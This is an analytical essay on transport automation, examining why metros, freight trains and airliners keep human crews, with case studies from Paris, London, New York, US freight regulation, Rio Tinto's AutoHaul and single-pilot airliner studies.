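Line 1 was already a GoA2 railway. Its automatic train control dated from 1972, according to *Automation of Paris' oldest metro line*, a set of slides by RATP managers Fourtune, Churchill and colleagues (2012). For nearly forty years, drivers had sat in the cabs of trains that could drive themselves between stations. The train control and the even older signals were due for replacement, which gave RATP an opportunity to automate further.

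RATP decided to go ahead only if it first reached an agreement with its staff. Line 1 had about 250 drivers, many of them recruited as graduates, and the company did not want to lose them. It began talks with the unions in 2007 and reached an agreement that year. Drivers could move to another line, retrain for a more senior job in the control room or stations, or, if near the end of their careers, stay until the conversion and then retire.

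The platforms were a harder problem than the software. Most of the control system had already worked on Line 14, but Line 1's platforms were not designed to carry doors and had to be strengthened and raised. The builders worked in shifts of about three hours a night, and RATP closed stations one at a time while the concrete set, sending passengers to the next station along. Fourtune and colleagues add that the builders worked to within a centimeter and the Swiss door company to within a millimeter, so joining the doors to the platforms required a special brace.

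Trains with and without drivers shared the line for more than a year. The first eight automated trains entered service in November 2011, and the last trains with drivers left in February 2013, according to RATP's *Metro line 1*.

The project cost €600 million. Trains took €400 million, control and communications systems €150 million, and platform doors the rest. RATP expected to recover the added investment in less than ten years. It moved Line 1's existing trains, which were only about 20 years old, to Line 4 to replace older ones, so much of the money for trains met a need that Paris had anyway. If the added investment was the other €200 million, the saving needed for each driver's job was at least

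€200,000,000 ÷ 10 years ÷ 250 drivers = €80,000 a year

That is probably more than a driver cost, and most of the drivers stayed on the payroll in other jobs, so other gains must have counted too. Fourtune and colleagues expected about 10 percent more capacity at rush hour. They also expected that trains could be added at an hour's notice, whereas changing the timetable had taken three months when trains had drivers.

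RATP and its unions are also said to have an unwritten agreement to automate only one line at a time, which is hard to confirm. It fits the fact that Line 4 was the only Paris conversion on UITP's 2018 list of confirmed projects. But converting Line 1 occupied as many as 100 RATP engineers, so a shortage of specialists or money would also have led RATP to convert one line at a time.

### London: a conversion that would not pay

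In 2020 Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground, studied the same change for its whole network. Boris Johnson's government had called for driverless trains to be a condition of TfL's pandemic funding. Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'* reported that the leaked study put the capital cost of GoA4 at over £7 billion and the net cost at £5.6 billion after extra revenue and savings. On those figures, GoA4 would have earned back only about a fifth of its capital cost. TfL concluded that it would not cover its cost on any line.

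London Underground has 11 lines, so £7 billion comes to about £640 million a line. That is not very different from the cost of Line 1 in Paris, although the two figures are in different currencies and a decade apart. The projects differ more in what the money would buy. TfL judged that the cheaper grades, which keep a person on the train, had a much stronger case. BBC's *Driverless trains 'poor value' says leaked TfL study* described the version TfL thought reasonable, in which trains run automatically, a driver or attendant controls the doors, and the system is installed as part of a wider upgrade. New signals already allow trains to run closer together, so removing the driver afterward adds less.

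TfL was in a bitter funding dispute with the government when it did this study, and it had little reason to make the government's idea look good. The drivers' union, Aslef, welcomed the result and called driverless trains a "politically-driven fantasy". Still, the estimate follows the same logic as the Paris one. TfL found that the case was strongest on lines such as the Bakerloo and Central, where it already planned renewals, and much weaker where it would have had to refit existing trains and equipment.

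A government inquiry into automating the Piccadilly and Waterloo & City lines went no further. In December 2024 the mayor, Sadiq Khan, said that driverless trains "would cost billions of pounds on each line" and that the work should stop (Cunningham, *TfL has officially axed plans for driverless tube trains in London*). Khan's figure is much higher than the average in the leaked study, perhaps because it includes new trains and signals that a line would eventually need with or without drivers. The Piccadilly line was due to get new trains within about a year, so the cheapest time to convert it had probably passed.

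The Docklands Light Railway had no drivers, and Paris had converted a 112-year-old line to driverless operation. The drivers on other London trains were therefore not evidence that the technology didn't work, although a forecast that those trains would keep their drivers would have been right.

### New York: two people on a train that drives itself

On New York's L and 7 lines, software drives the train. The conductor opens and closes the doors, and the operator has few duties left, one of which is to press a button every 20 seconds to show that they are alert. *MTA should eliminate some jobs to prepare for budget woes, watchdog writes* (Nessen, 2026) describes these jobs and reports a proposal by the Citizens Budget Commission, a fiscal watchdog, to have one worker per train instead of two. The commission estimates that this would save $36.5 million a year on the L and 7, and $500 million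 a year if the MTA, which runs the subway, did it on every line.

Most New York subway lines have two-person crews because of a labor contract, Dieterle explains in *Why Can't New York Get Rid of 2-Person Subway Crews?* One-person crews have run some services since 2005, including shuttles and parts of the A, G, M and 5 lines. In 2025 the Transport Workers Union pushed for a state law that would have put a conductor on every train of two or more cars. The bill passed the Assembly 144 to 0 and the Senate 57 to 2, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on December 19, 2025. She objected that it would cost as much as $10 million a year and keep the MTA from getting the full benefit of its new trains and signals.

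Supporters of the bill argued that a second person makes trains safer. Researchers at New York University looked at more than 400 subway and commuter rail lines in 36 selected cities and found that fewer than 6.25 percent had two-person crews, as the Marron Institute reported in *Transit Costs Project Questions Two Person Crews on NYC Subways*. Trains on the rest ran with one operator or none. This shows that New York's practice is unusual, and that most rail operators elsewhere think one person can manage or that nobody is needed. The researchers did not compare accident rates, so their count does not show that one person is as safe as two.

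The TWU points to fires, evacuations and crime. Its *Keep Conductors on New York City's Subway Trains* reports a poll in which 87 percent of respondents supported a law requiring a conductor and 61 percent opposed fully automated trains. The union published the poll during a campaign, so it probably overstates the support, but the public distrust could be real, as it was for elevators in the 1950s. The Effective Transit Alliance, an advocacy group, likened the bill to requiring an operator in every elevator, according to Streetsblog's *Hochul Will Veto Controversial Bill Mandating Two Operators on Most Subway Trains*.

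The veto left the contract and the crews in place. In June 2026 both houses passed another bill, which would keep conductors on the lines that have them and let existing one-person service continue. Stark-Miller's *Subway staffing* (2026) noted that it still needed the governor's signature. Opponents argued that the bill would waste much of the money New York is spending on signals. Reinvent Albany's *Memo of Opposition* (2026) put the signal spending at $5.0 billion in the MTA's 2020–24 capital program and $5.4 billion in the next one.

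The contract expired in May 2026. Preserving two-person crews was one of the union's aims in the talks, and the MTA's opening demands included higher health contributions from workers. In November John Chiarello, president of the union's New York local, recommended a tentative deal with raises of 4 and 4.5 percent over two years. The local's executive committee rejected it on November 20, mainly because it increased the penalties for chronic absenteeism, according to The Chief's *Local 100 contract agreement with MTA rejected by union's executive committee* (2026). Train crews were not the reason for the rejection. The larger executive board had yet to decide but was unlikely to approve the deal, and new talks might not start until 2027. New York law keeps the terms of an expired public contract in force until the two sides sign another, so the L and 7 kept their two-person crews.

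The contract requires the second crew member, so their presence is almost no evidence that harder automation is far off (the likelihood ratio is about 1). If the MTA were free to set crew sizes, it could cut the crew from two to one immediately, but it could not run the L with nobody on board until it had equipped the line to protect the platforms and deal with emergencies.

### Why old lines wait

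Paris, London and New York have old networks, and few old networks have converted lines to automated operation. In 2018 UITP expected conversions to supply less than 7 percent of the growth in automated lines over the following decade, with all of the conversions in Europe.

To convert a line, an operator has to replace or heavily modify the signals and trains and put barriers or detectors in the stations. This equipment wears out at different times. If the trains have 20 years left, the operator must scrap them early, rebuild them, or find another line that can use them, as RATP did. According to UITP, an operator that times the conversion to the end of the old equipment's life can recover the cost within a decade. Converting at another time costs more, and the next good opportunity may be decades away. The Empire State Building faced the same choice with its elevators, but could replace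 them a few at a time.

A city automating an existing line must also keep the trains running during the conversion and find other jobs for the drivers. A new line has no drivers or passengers yet. Its builders can design straight platforms with doors from the start and pay only the extra cost of automation.

How much metro automation people see therefore depends on where they live. In the Middle East and North Africa, where metro length more than tripled between 2010 and 2023, UITP's figures imply that about 23 percent of it was fully automated. In North America, where it grew by 9 percent, the share was about 7 percent. If a New Yorker judges the technology by local trains, those trains mostly reflect decisions that engineers made before GoA4 existed.

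New metro lines are not always automated, however. China had almost no automated track in 2012, three decades after GoA4 first worked, and then built thousands of kilometers of metro, most of it with staff on the trains. The reason may have been a lack of domestic technology. China opened its first fully automated line with domestic technology in Beijing in December 2017, and UITP then counted 37 more lines planned for the next five years. The government had encouraged this by requiring communications-based train control on metros and having universities write common specifications for it.

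Early GoA4 lines were also small. As with push-button elevators, operators began where traffic was light, but UITP reported in 2018 that three quarters of automated line length used trains for 300 people or more. In 1990 it was reasonable to doubt that the technology could handle a line as busy as Paris Line 1, but that doubt was much harder to defend after 2013.

### Are tunnels and platforms technical limits?

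A fair objection is that all this treats the software as the whole of the technology. To do the job on an old metro, an unstaffed train must drive well and also cope with real conditions, including curved platforms, narrow tunnels and passengers who may have to walk out in the dark.

The Paris metro is evidence against much of this. Line 1 has very sharp curves, the worst of them at Bastille, where the original builders had to cross a waterway on a low bridge. RATP took longer to install platform doors there than anywhere else on the line, but it succeeded. Engineers worried that the old trains, which were still running and had less accurate control equipment than the new system, would not stop in line with the doors. These trains missed about once in 10,000 stops.

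RATP also divided the driver's safety work into separate tasks and required the new system to do better than a driver at all of them. Fourtune and colleagues counted over 165 risks that the project had to address. For example, a passenger might be trapped between the platform doors and the train, so RATP installed sensors in the gap. The project also had to make it safe for drivers to walk through a depot where other trains moved by themselves. The physical obstacles at Line 1 were therefore expensive to overcome, but not impossible.

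Paris is weaker evidence about evacuation because its stations are close together, so a rescue team is never far from a stranded train. New York's 2026 bill cites emergencies in tunnels and on bridges, where help may take longer to arrive. *Rail Engineer* said the shallow lines of the London Underground were similar enough to the Paris Metro, but that the deep ones "would need careful thought". Some people who follow London transport expect driverless trains there to still carry an attendant, as they do on the Docklands Light Railway. So staff on the deep lines are somewhat better evidence of a technical limit than staff on the shallow ones, although TfL objected to driverless trains on both because of the cost.

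## Freight trains

A freight train in the United States usually has two people on board, an engineer who drives and a conductor who is in charge of the train. Freight trains are harder to automate than metros because they cross roads and run for hundreds of miles through open country where anyone can walk onto the track. A person in a freight train's cab might therefore be better evidence than a person in a metro's cab that there is something machines can't do. But railroads have a long record of keeping crew members on trains after a machine had taken over their main job.

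### The diesel fireman

The fireman on a steam locomotive kept the fire burning under the boiler. Firemen also watched the track and signals from the left side of the cab, because the engineer sat on the right (*225 F. Supp. 11*). Diesel locomotives, which appeared in the late 1920s (*385 F.2d 581*), had no fire to feed, but they still carried firemen. The railroads wanted to remove them but could not, because union contracts required firemen and some states, including Arkansas, had laws that fixed the size of freight crews.

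The union's one serious argument was that the fireman served as a second lookout. A presidential commission reported in February 1962 that freight and yard locomotives rarely needed a fireman to run safely. It made an exception for yard locomotives without a dead-man control, a device that stops the engine if the driver lets go of it. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the commission's findings in *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969). The commission had asked what the fireman still did once his main task was gone, and whether a cheap device could do that too.

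The unions rejected its conclusions and threatened to strike. In 1963 Congress imposed arbitration, which it had never done in peacetime. Time magazine reported that the arbitration board ruled almost all of the 33,000 firemen on diesel freight and yard trains "not necessary" and said the railroads should gradually phase them out. The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963) put the cut at 90 percent of the jobs, or about 30,000. The award expired, the unions and railroads went back to court, and in January 1970, some forty years after the first diesels, a federal judge was still ruling on how many people a freight train needed.

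### From five people to two

New technology shrank train crews from around five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026).

Labor agreements then required at least two people per crew, as Fortune's *Why rail companies are pushing for one-person train crews* (2015) explained, so a railroad that wanted one-person crews had to negotiate for them. In 2014 BNSF, one of the largest American railroads, reached a deal to allow them on tracks with automatic safety equipment, but the union's members voted it down.

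The United States had no federal rule on train crew size until 2024. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, took up the question after a disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. A crude oil train derailed in the town, and the fires and explosions killed 47 people. The engineer, who was the only crew member, had not properly secured the train after parking it for the night. The FRA proposed a two-person rule in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019, saying that its accident data did not show one-person crews to be less safe. A federal appeals court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, and the agency started again.

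The rule that took effect in June 2024 requires two people on a train unless an exception applies. Smaller railroads can keep one-person operations they had already run for at least two years. They can also start new ones by notifying the FRA, provided the trains carry no hazardous materials. The largest railroads need the agency's approval and must show that one person would be as safe as two. None of these exceptions would let a railroad run trains on its main line with an empty cab.

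Six railroads and two trade groups sued. On August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the FRA's two-person crew rule by two votes to one. Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented and would have struck it down as arbitrary, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule*. The railroads' strongest argument was that the FRA had no data showing that one person is less safe than two. The majority answered that an agency may act on research, reasoned predictions and first-hand accounts, and need not wait for enough crashes to compile statistics. That standard is sensible for a safety regulator, but a rule that meets it is very little evidence of what a machine could do.

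Congress may go further. In May 2026 a House committee voted 54 to 11 to add a rail safety measure that would require two-person crews to a highway bill, and President Trump supported the measure (Bloomberg Law, *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel*, 2026). In July Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Senate committee in charge of highways, was leaning against attaching it to any temporary extension of the existing law (Ogozalek and Marquette, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*, 2026).

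### What the last two people cost

Removing crews from freight trains would save very little per load, though contracts and rules can hold back even changes that would save a lot. Dale Lewis, a former director of strategic analysis at the railroad CSX, told Undark that a freight train can carry up to 300 truckloads across the United States with seven two-person crews, and that the payoff from removing them is "not a very big number."

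The comparison with a truck can be worked out roughly. A driver who covers 550 miles a day needs about five days to cross the country with one load. If everyone involved costs $500 a day, a figure chosen only for illustration, and each train crew works one day, then:

train: 7 crews × 2 people × $500 ÷ 300 loads ≈ $23 per load

truck: 5 days × $500 = $2,500 per load

The truck uses more than a hundred times as much driving labor for each load. A half-full train costs $47 a load, which hardly changes the comparison. This calculation leaves out the trucks that carry containers to and from the rail yard, but those would need drivers whether or not the train did. On these numbers, if someone invented a perfect driverless truck and a perfect driverless train on the same day, only the truck would attract much investment. This is one reason to expect driverless road vehicles before driverless freight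 trains.

Railroads still want smaller crews. Removing one person saves about $3,500 on each cross-country train in this example, and a large railroad runs many trains. The railroads told the Eleventh Circuit that lost labor savings were the rule's largest cost, although the court found that they had not supported this claim. Automation might also save fuel and let trains run faster and closer together.

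Railroads also worry about autonomous trucks. In Stephens (2024), *A rebuttal*, Union Pacific's chief executive, Jim Vena, argued for one-person crews, saying railroads could not ignore autonomous trucks. In Insurance Journal's *Railroad Industry Being Left Behind in Drive to Autonomous Transportation* (2016), Peter Mills, who ran the Indiana Rail Road, complained that one part of the Department of Transportation wanted two people on every freight train while another planned to spend billions on driverless trucks.

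The complaint about unequal treatment is fair, but smaller crews would do little to help railroads compete with driverless trucks. If driverless trucks removed the $2,500 of labor from a truckload, a railroad that ran its trains without crews would offset only $23 of that saving.

### What positive train control does

American railroads have already automated part of the engineer's job. Positive train control (PTC) monitors each train's position and speed, and applies the brakes if the train is exceeding what the signals and track allow and the engineer fails to brake. Congress required it in 2008, after a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Installing it took about twelve years and cost some $10 billion, according to *Autonomous Trains Are Ready to Roll* (Pressman 2019). The Federal Railroad Administration had earlier concluded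 that the benefits did not justify the cost.

PTC prevents four kinds of accident:

- collisions between trains
- derailments caused by speeding
- trains entering a section of track where people are working
- trains running through a switch left in the wrong position

Positive train control (PTC) is a check on the driver, and it does not drive the train or detect a truck stuck on a crossing. The Federal Railroad Administration counted eight safety functions of a conductor that PTC does not perform, and it pointed to outages and malfunctions in installed systems.

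Even so, PTC supplies much of what a driverless train would need. Steve Ditmeyer, one of its original developers, said that with PTC "autonomous trains are technically feasible", according to the Reason Foundation's *Why Not Autonomous Trains*, an argument for automation by a former railroad executive. American main lines have only had the full system since about 2020. Before then, those lines had no driverless trains partly because they lacked the signaling system.

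### Open track

In Franzen's *Why Don't We Have Driverless Trains Yet?*, Burkhard Stadlmann, a professor at the University of Applied Sciences Upper Austria, pointed out that operators of automated metros can assume the line is clear. A freight railroad can't assume that over thousands of miles.

A person in the cab is of limited help with obstacles, however, because a freight train can take a mile or more to stop, compared with about 300 feet for a fast-moving car. If a train is going 50 miles an hour and the engineer sees a stalled truck half a mile ahead, the engineer can sound the horn and brake, but the train will still hit the truck. Software has to match that performance, which is a much lower standard than the one for driverless cars.

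Engineers who know a route also notice small changes and report them before they become dangerous. One former engineer told the FRA about a young child on the track who did not react to the horn or the bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to warn the child and, in the engineer's view, saved the child's life. A camera could have seen the child but could not have gone out to give a warning.

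Handling breakdowns may be the hardest part of automating freight trains. Some are now nearly three miles long, so a conductor may have to walk for an hour to inspect a car at the back. With nobody on board, the train waits until someone drives out, and it may block every road it is standing across. Crew members can separate the cars to open a crossing, and the FRA heard about an ambulance that would have waited far longer without a second crew member to do this. Crews also set hand brakes and tell firefighters what the cars contain. A railroad could do all of this with mobile teams, as RATP does in Paris, but teams in the American West would have much farther to travel.

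These difficulties are real, and before 2018 it was reasonable to think that they might prevent driverless freight service. A driverless freight train had been tested in Canada as early as 1962, but the test did not show that one could run in regular service.

### AutoHaul

The mining company Rio Tinto moves iron ore from its mines in the Pilbara region of Western Australia to the coast on its own railway. In 2012 it announced AutoHaul, a project to run the trains with no one on board, the equivalent of GoA4 on a metro. It expected the system to cost US$518 million and to be operating in 2015, according to *Rio Tinto trims iron ore production amid driverless train delays* (Hoyle, 2016).

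In April 2016 Rio Tinto was still testing AutoHaul, its driverless train system, and cut its forecast of 2017 ore production because of the delay. The first fully autonomous trip came in October 2017. Regulators approved the system in May 2018, a train made the first driverless delivery from mine to port that July, and Rio Tinto finished installing the software on its locomotives in December. The project ran more than three years late, and its approved budget rose to US$940 million, about 80 percent over the original, according to iTnews' *Rio Tinto's robot train budget soars above $1bn*.

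Software was a large part of the problem. Mining Technology blamed software glitches for the whole delay, while Mining.com's *Rio Tinto rolls out 'world's biggest robot' in Pilbara* attributed it only partly to software. In 2016, Rio Tinto listed the careful introduction of software upgrades as one of two issues, according to Engineering News' *World's biggest robots delay dims zeal to automate mine trains*. It's less clear how much of the extra US$422 million was due to software, because the company would not discuss the increase with iTnews. Software problems probably caused most of the delay, and the delay probably caused much of the extra cost.

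The finished system covers about 200 locomotives and more than 1,700 km of track, according to Rio Tinto. The trains are 2.4 km long and pass through 42 public level crossings, which the company fitted with cameras. Controllers in Perth, 1,500 km away, set the routes and watch the camera feeds. By 2019 the trains had run more than 4.5 million km without a driver.

Most of the gain from AutoHaul came from eliminating crew changes and the road journeys they required, rather than from saving drivers' wages, which are spread over a very large load. A round trip averages 800 km and takes about 40 hours with loading and unloading, far longer than one driver's shift. Rio Tinto therefore had to take drivers out to trains in the desert and bring others back, which added up to almost 1.5 million km of road travel a year. Automation was also expected to let the same railway carry more ore, which is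 why the delay reduced the production forecast.

Ownership also mattered because Rio Tinto, which owned the mines, the trains and the track, kept all the savings and had no other railroad's trains to accommodate. The company said it did not expect AutoHaul to lead to any dismissals in 2019.

Those advantages did not make the decision obvious. BHP, a rival iron ore miner in Australia, suggested in 2014 that it might use automated trains, but said in 2016 that it had no immediate plans to. By then the price of iron ore had fallen 74 percent from its peak, and the only large project of this kind was late. No American crew rule applied to BHP. That it still used drivers in 2016 was decent evidence that the technology was expensive and unproven, but the conclusion that automated trains were decades away would have proved wrong within about two years.

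Pessimistic forecasts have held up better for public railways. Franzen, writing when Rio Tinto's trains still had drivers, thought crewless trains on open track were unlikely for the foreseeable future, and blamed money, labor agreements and public opinion more than technology. The forecast was right for the American network, but the start of AutoHaul proved it wrong for railways in general. In 2019, the financial analyst Matt Elkott told Pressman to expect extensive automation in the rail industry within five to seven years. That period ends in 2026, and two-person crews are still standard.

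New companies are trying to get around the problem by changing the train. Parallel Systems, based in Los Angeles, has developed self-driving, battery-powered rail vehicles that need no locomotive, according to an interview with its founder in Robotics and Automation News (2026). Lewis's arithmetic helps explain the appeal. A vehicle that carries only a load or two could never pay for its own crew, so automation is worth far more per load on small trains. Intramotev is to develop what Progressive Railroading (2026) called the first federally regulated case for autonomous rail cars. Neither project is yet evidence of regular driverless service on a main line.

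### How much each obstacle explains

Freight trains carry a conductor and an engineer for different reasons. Until 2024, the conductor was there almost entirely because of contracts. Since then, the reasons have been contracts and the federal rule. Some small railroads already run trains with one person, so technology is at most a minor reason for keeping the conductor.

The engineer's case is more mixed. Until about 2018 technology was an obstacle, because nobody had run a heavy freight train without a crew in regular service on open track, and most American lines lacked the train control needed to try. Since then the main obstacle has probably been the small savings. A railroad would have to spend heavily on sensors, crossings and rescue teams, then persuade its unions and the FRA, to save about $12 a load more than a one-person crew would save.

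Suppose that, given those obstacles, a working driverless train for the American network would have only a 5 percent chance of being in regular use by now. The engineer's presence then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, which raises a 50 percent belief that the technology is infeasible to 51 percent. AutoHaul runs one company's trains through a desert, whereas the American network has many owners, passenger trains and far more crossings. Driverless trains may not yet be able to handle all this, but the evidence has to come from the crossings and the breakdowns, since an engineer would very likely be in the cab either way.

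## Airliners

Around 1950, an airliner crossing an ocean could have five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. It now needs only the two pilots, although long flights carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. In the 1970s, airlines kept flight engineers largely out of habit or because of union pressure. Those reasons only partly explain why airlines still use two pilots, even though airliners can land themselves.

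### From five people to two

Airliner crews grew before they shrank. In 1931 American regulators began to require a copilot only on larger aircraft, and most airliners flew with one pilot. Pan American began carrying a mechanic on some flights in 1933 to make repairs at remote stops. In 1935 it added a flight engineer to the crew of its flying boats, according to *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981).

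Radio operators exchanged messages in Morse code until voice radio worked well enough over long distances for pilots to take over the job. Navigators worked out the aircraft's position from the stars and radio beacons. By the early 1970s airlines could cross oceans without navigators by using inertial navigation, which tracks position by measuring the aircraft's accelerations.

The flight engineer sat behind the pilots at a panel of dials and switches and looked after the engines, fuel, electricity, hydraulics and cabin pressure. Manufacturers learned to automate most of this work too, but unions and airlines argued about the engineer's job for more than thirty years.

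### The dispute over the third seat

In 1947, after a series of accidents to four-engine airliners, the Civil Aeronautics Board held hearings on crew size. Flight engineers and the pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), wanted a third crew member to help with heavier traffic, more complicated aircraft and constant radio calls. The airlines replied that domestic flights no longer needed anyone to do the engineer's old jobs, such as repairs at remote airfields. In 1948 the Board required a flight engineer on every airliner with a certified takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds.

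Weight is a crude measure of a crew's workload. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped the weight rule for new aircraft and judged them by workload instead. It certified the DC-9 for a crew of two that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

Many 737s still flew with three-person crews. According to ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard*, Boeing required a third person on the first 737s, partly because of the union's policy. But the FAA required only two, so the third was there because of labor agreements and arbitration. In 1970 federal arbitrators required three-person crews on United's 737s for the length of a contract, and three other airlines followed. In 1971 an arbitrator let Aloha Airlines use two-person crews on the 737 because its flights were in good weather and light traffic. Pilots at Wien, which also flew 737s, went on strike in 1977 over a cut to two-person crews and accepted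 the cut in 1979. According to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, United kept three-person crews until 1981.

In 1975, Aloha flew the 737 with two people in the cockpit and United flew it with three. Passengers on the two airlines would have reached different conclusions about the same technology, like the residents of Lawrence and Lowell with their telephones.

### What the 1981 task force found

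In August 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9, to be flown by a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association objected strongly. In March 1981 President Reagan appointed a three-member task force, chaired by John McLucas, and gave it 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and future jets.

Most supporters of three-person crews argued that a third person gave an extra margin of safety, not that two-person crews were unsafe. They said that pilots could run out of time in bad weather or heavy traffic, and that one of them might fall ill. They also said that the automated systems failed more often than manufacturers admitted and sometimes added to the pilots' work, and that a third person helped spot other aircraft. Supporters of two-person crews replied that a third person with little to do would be bored and would distract the pilots.

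McLucas and colleagues examined 230 accidents involving scheduled US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. They classed 74 as crew-related, meaning investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
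| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The large gap in the first row came mostly from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747, which had a crew of three. None of the other differences was statistically significant. Three-person crews did better in the last row, but most accidents happen near airports, so rates per departure are more meaningful than rates per hour.

Some evidence did support the unions. Two-person crews seemed to report straying from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews, although these reports were voluntary and often omitted the crew size. When three-person crews reported a near miss that they had noticed in time, the third crew member had seen the other aircraft first 37 percent of the time, compared with about a third if all three had looked equally hard. The engineers were therefore useful lookouts, but the figure does not show how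 often the pilots would have missed the other aircraft without them.

In July 1981 the task force concluded that two- and three-person crews had "statistically indistinguishable safety records" and that a third person on the DC-9-80 "would not be justified in the interest of safety." It reached the same conclusion about the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, provided they passed certification.

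Boeing had prepared for either a two-person or a three-person crew. *Boeing 757/767 Commonality Design Philosophy* (1981) reported that the two cockpits shared 75 percent of their replaceable units. Boeing finished the first 30 767s with the original three-person cockpit and converted them for two people before delivery, according to TravelUpdate's *Why did Boeing make Ansett a special version of the 767*. The Australian airline Ansett had agreed to keep its flight engineers, so Boeing built Ansett's 767s with the new two-person cockpit, then moved some of the overhead controls to a side panel to make a station for the engineer. As with firemen on diesel locomotives, the engineers' presence did not show what the aircraft could do without them.

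### How an airliner lands itself

Automatic landing is older than the 737. Histories of aviation usually date its first use with paying passengers to June 1965, on a British European Airways flight from Paris to London. A typical automatic landing works like this:

1. The pilots choose the runway, get permission to land, set up the autopilot, and lower the flaps and landing gear on the way down.
2. Transmitters beside the runway send out two radio beams. One marks the center line of the runway and the other marks a descent of about three degrees. The autopilot steers the aircraft down the line where they cross.
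3. A radio altimeter measures the height above the ground. At roughly 50 feet the autopilot raises the nose to slow the descent, and the automatic throttle reduces the thrust.
4. If there is a crosswind, the aircraft has been pointing partly into the wind. The autopilot straightens it just before the wheels touch.
5. The autopilot follows the center-line beam along the runway while the automatic brakes slow the aircraft.

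For landings in thick fog, airliners use two or three autopilots that check one another, so that a single failure close to the ground does not cause a crash. The airport also needs transmitters that send accurate landing beams, and it must keep other aircraft and vehicles from disturbing the beams. In 1981 McLucas and colleagues were still recommending that every airport with airline service have landing beams, and that airports improve their equipment to keep up with aircraft that could land themselves.

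More than sixty years after the 1965 landing, there are still no airliners without pilots, though someone who saw it might reasonably have expected them within twenty years. This is so even though Airbus has flown an A350 that taxied, took off and landed by itself while its two pilots kept their hands close to the controls, according to FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops*.

### What an automatic landing leaves to the pilots

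An automatic landing is a planned procedure, done at a suitable airport with an aircraft that is working properly. Pilots are there in large part to handle flights where one of those conditions fails.

In 1989 an engine on a United DC-10 broke apart and destroyed all the hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. No procedure existed for this because the designers had thought it practically impossible. The crew and an instructor who happened to be on board steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people survived the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. Researchers wrote software that can steer this way only after the accident had shown that it might be useful.

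In February 2023, a FedEx cargo jet was landing in fog at Austin, Texas, on an approach that allows automatic landing, while a Southwest 737 was on the same runway. The FedEx first officer called off the landing just in time. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, cited the case against single-pilot plans, according to AVweb's *ALPA President Blasts Airbus-Driven Single-Pilot Initiative*. The case is good evidence against an autopilot that only follows radio beams, but weaker evidence against automation in general, since a system that tracked aircraft on the runway could also have given a warning.

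A pilot may also have to divert to another airport, weighing the weather, fuel, runway length, damage to the aircraft and sick passengers. If one pilot falls ill, the other has to notice and take over.

### The European study of single-pilot cruise

Section 121.385 of the US federal aviation regulations requires airlines to have at least two pilots on each flight. European rules require two on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 to relax this requirement during cruise, Travel Tomorrow reported. One pilot would fly alone while the other slept, and both would be in the cockpit for takeoff and landing. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations, and treated flying with one pilot from start to finish as a possible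 later stage.

EASA commissioned a study of whether cruising with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as cruising with two. The researchers surveyed pilots, interviewed manufacturers and ran experiments in A320 and A350 simulators, with one pilot away from the controls for up to two and a half hours. Rutten, Zon and Roelen published the results in June 2025 as *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*.

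Pilot illness was one of the hardest problems. In an older simulator study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation, and thought pilots would reject sensors attached to their bodies. A cabin crew member could look in every 15 minutes but might miss subtle signs, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

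The sleeping pilot is a poor backup at first, because people may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and in that time the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. In one simulated emergency, the pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. In the fatigue experiment, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period. But few crews took part, and they handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a single-pilot period. The engine fire was not a severe test, because the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit.

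Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that single-pilot cruise was as safe as flying with two pilots, but they did not conclude that it was dangerous. They based their assessment on current cockpits and could not estimate how much the systems under development would help, because the manufacturers had not given them details.

### How many flights would prove it

Suppose a regulator wants to know that flying with one pilot causes a fatal accident on fewer than one flight in 10 million. If the true rate is p per flight, the probability of seeing no accident in n flights is

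(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below p, the regulator needs enough accident-free flights that a rate of p would have produced such a clean record no more than 5 percent of the time:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

Under the statistical rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the fatal accident rate is below one in 10 million flights takes about 30 million flights without a fatal accident. If one occurs, the requirement rises to about 47 million flights.

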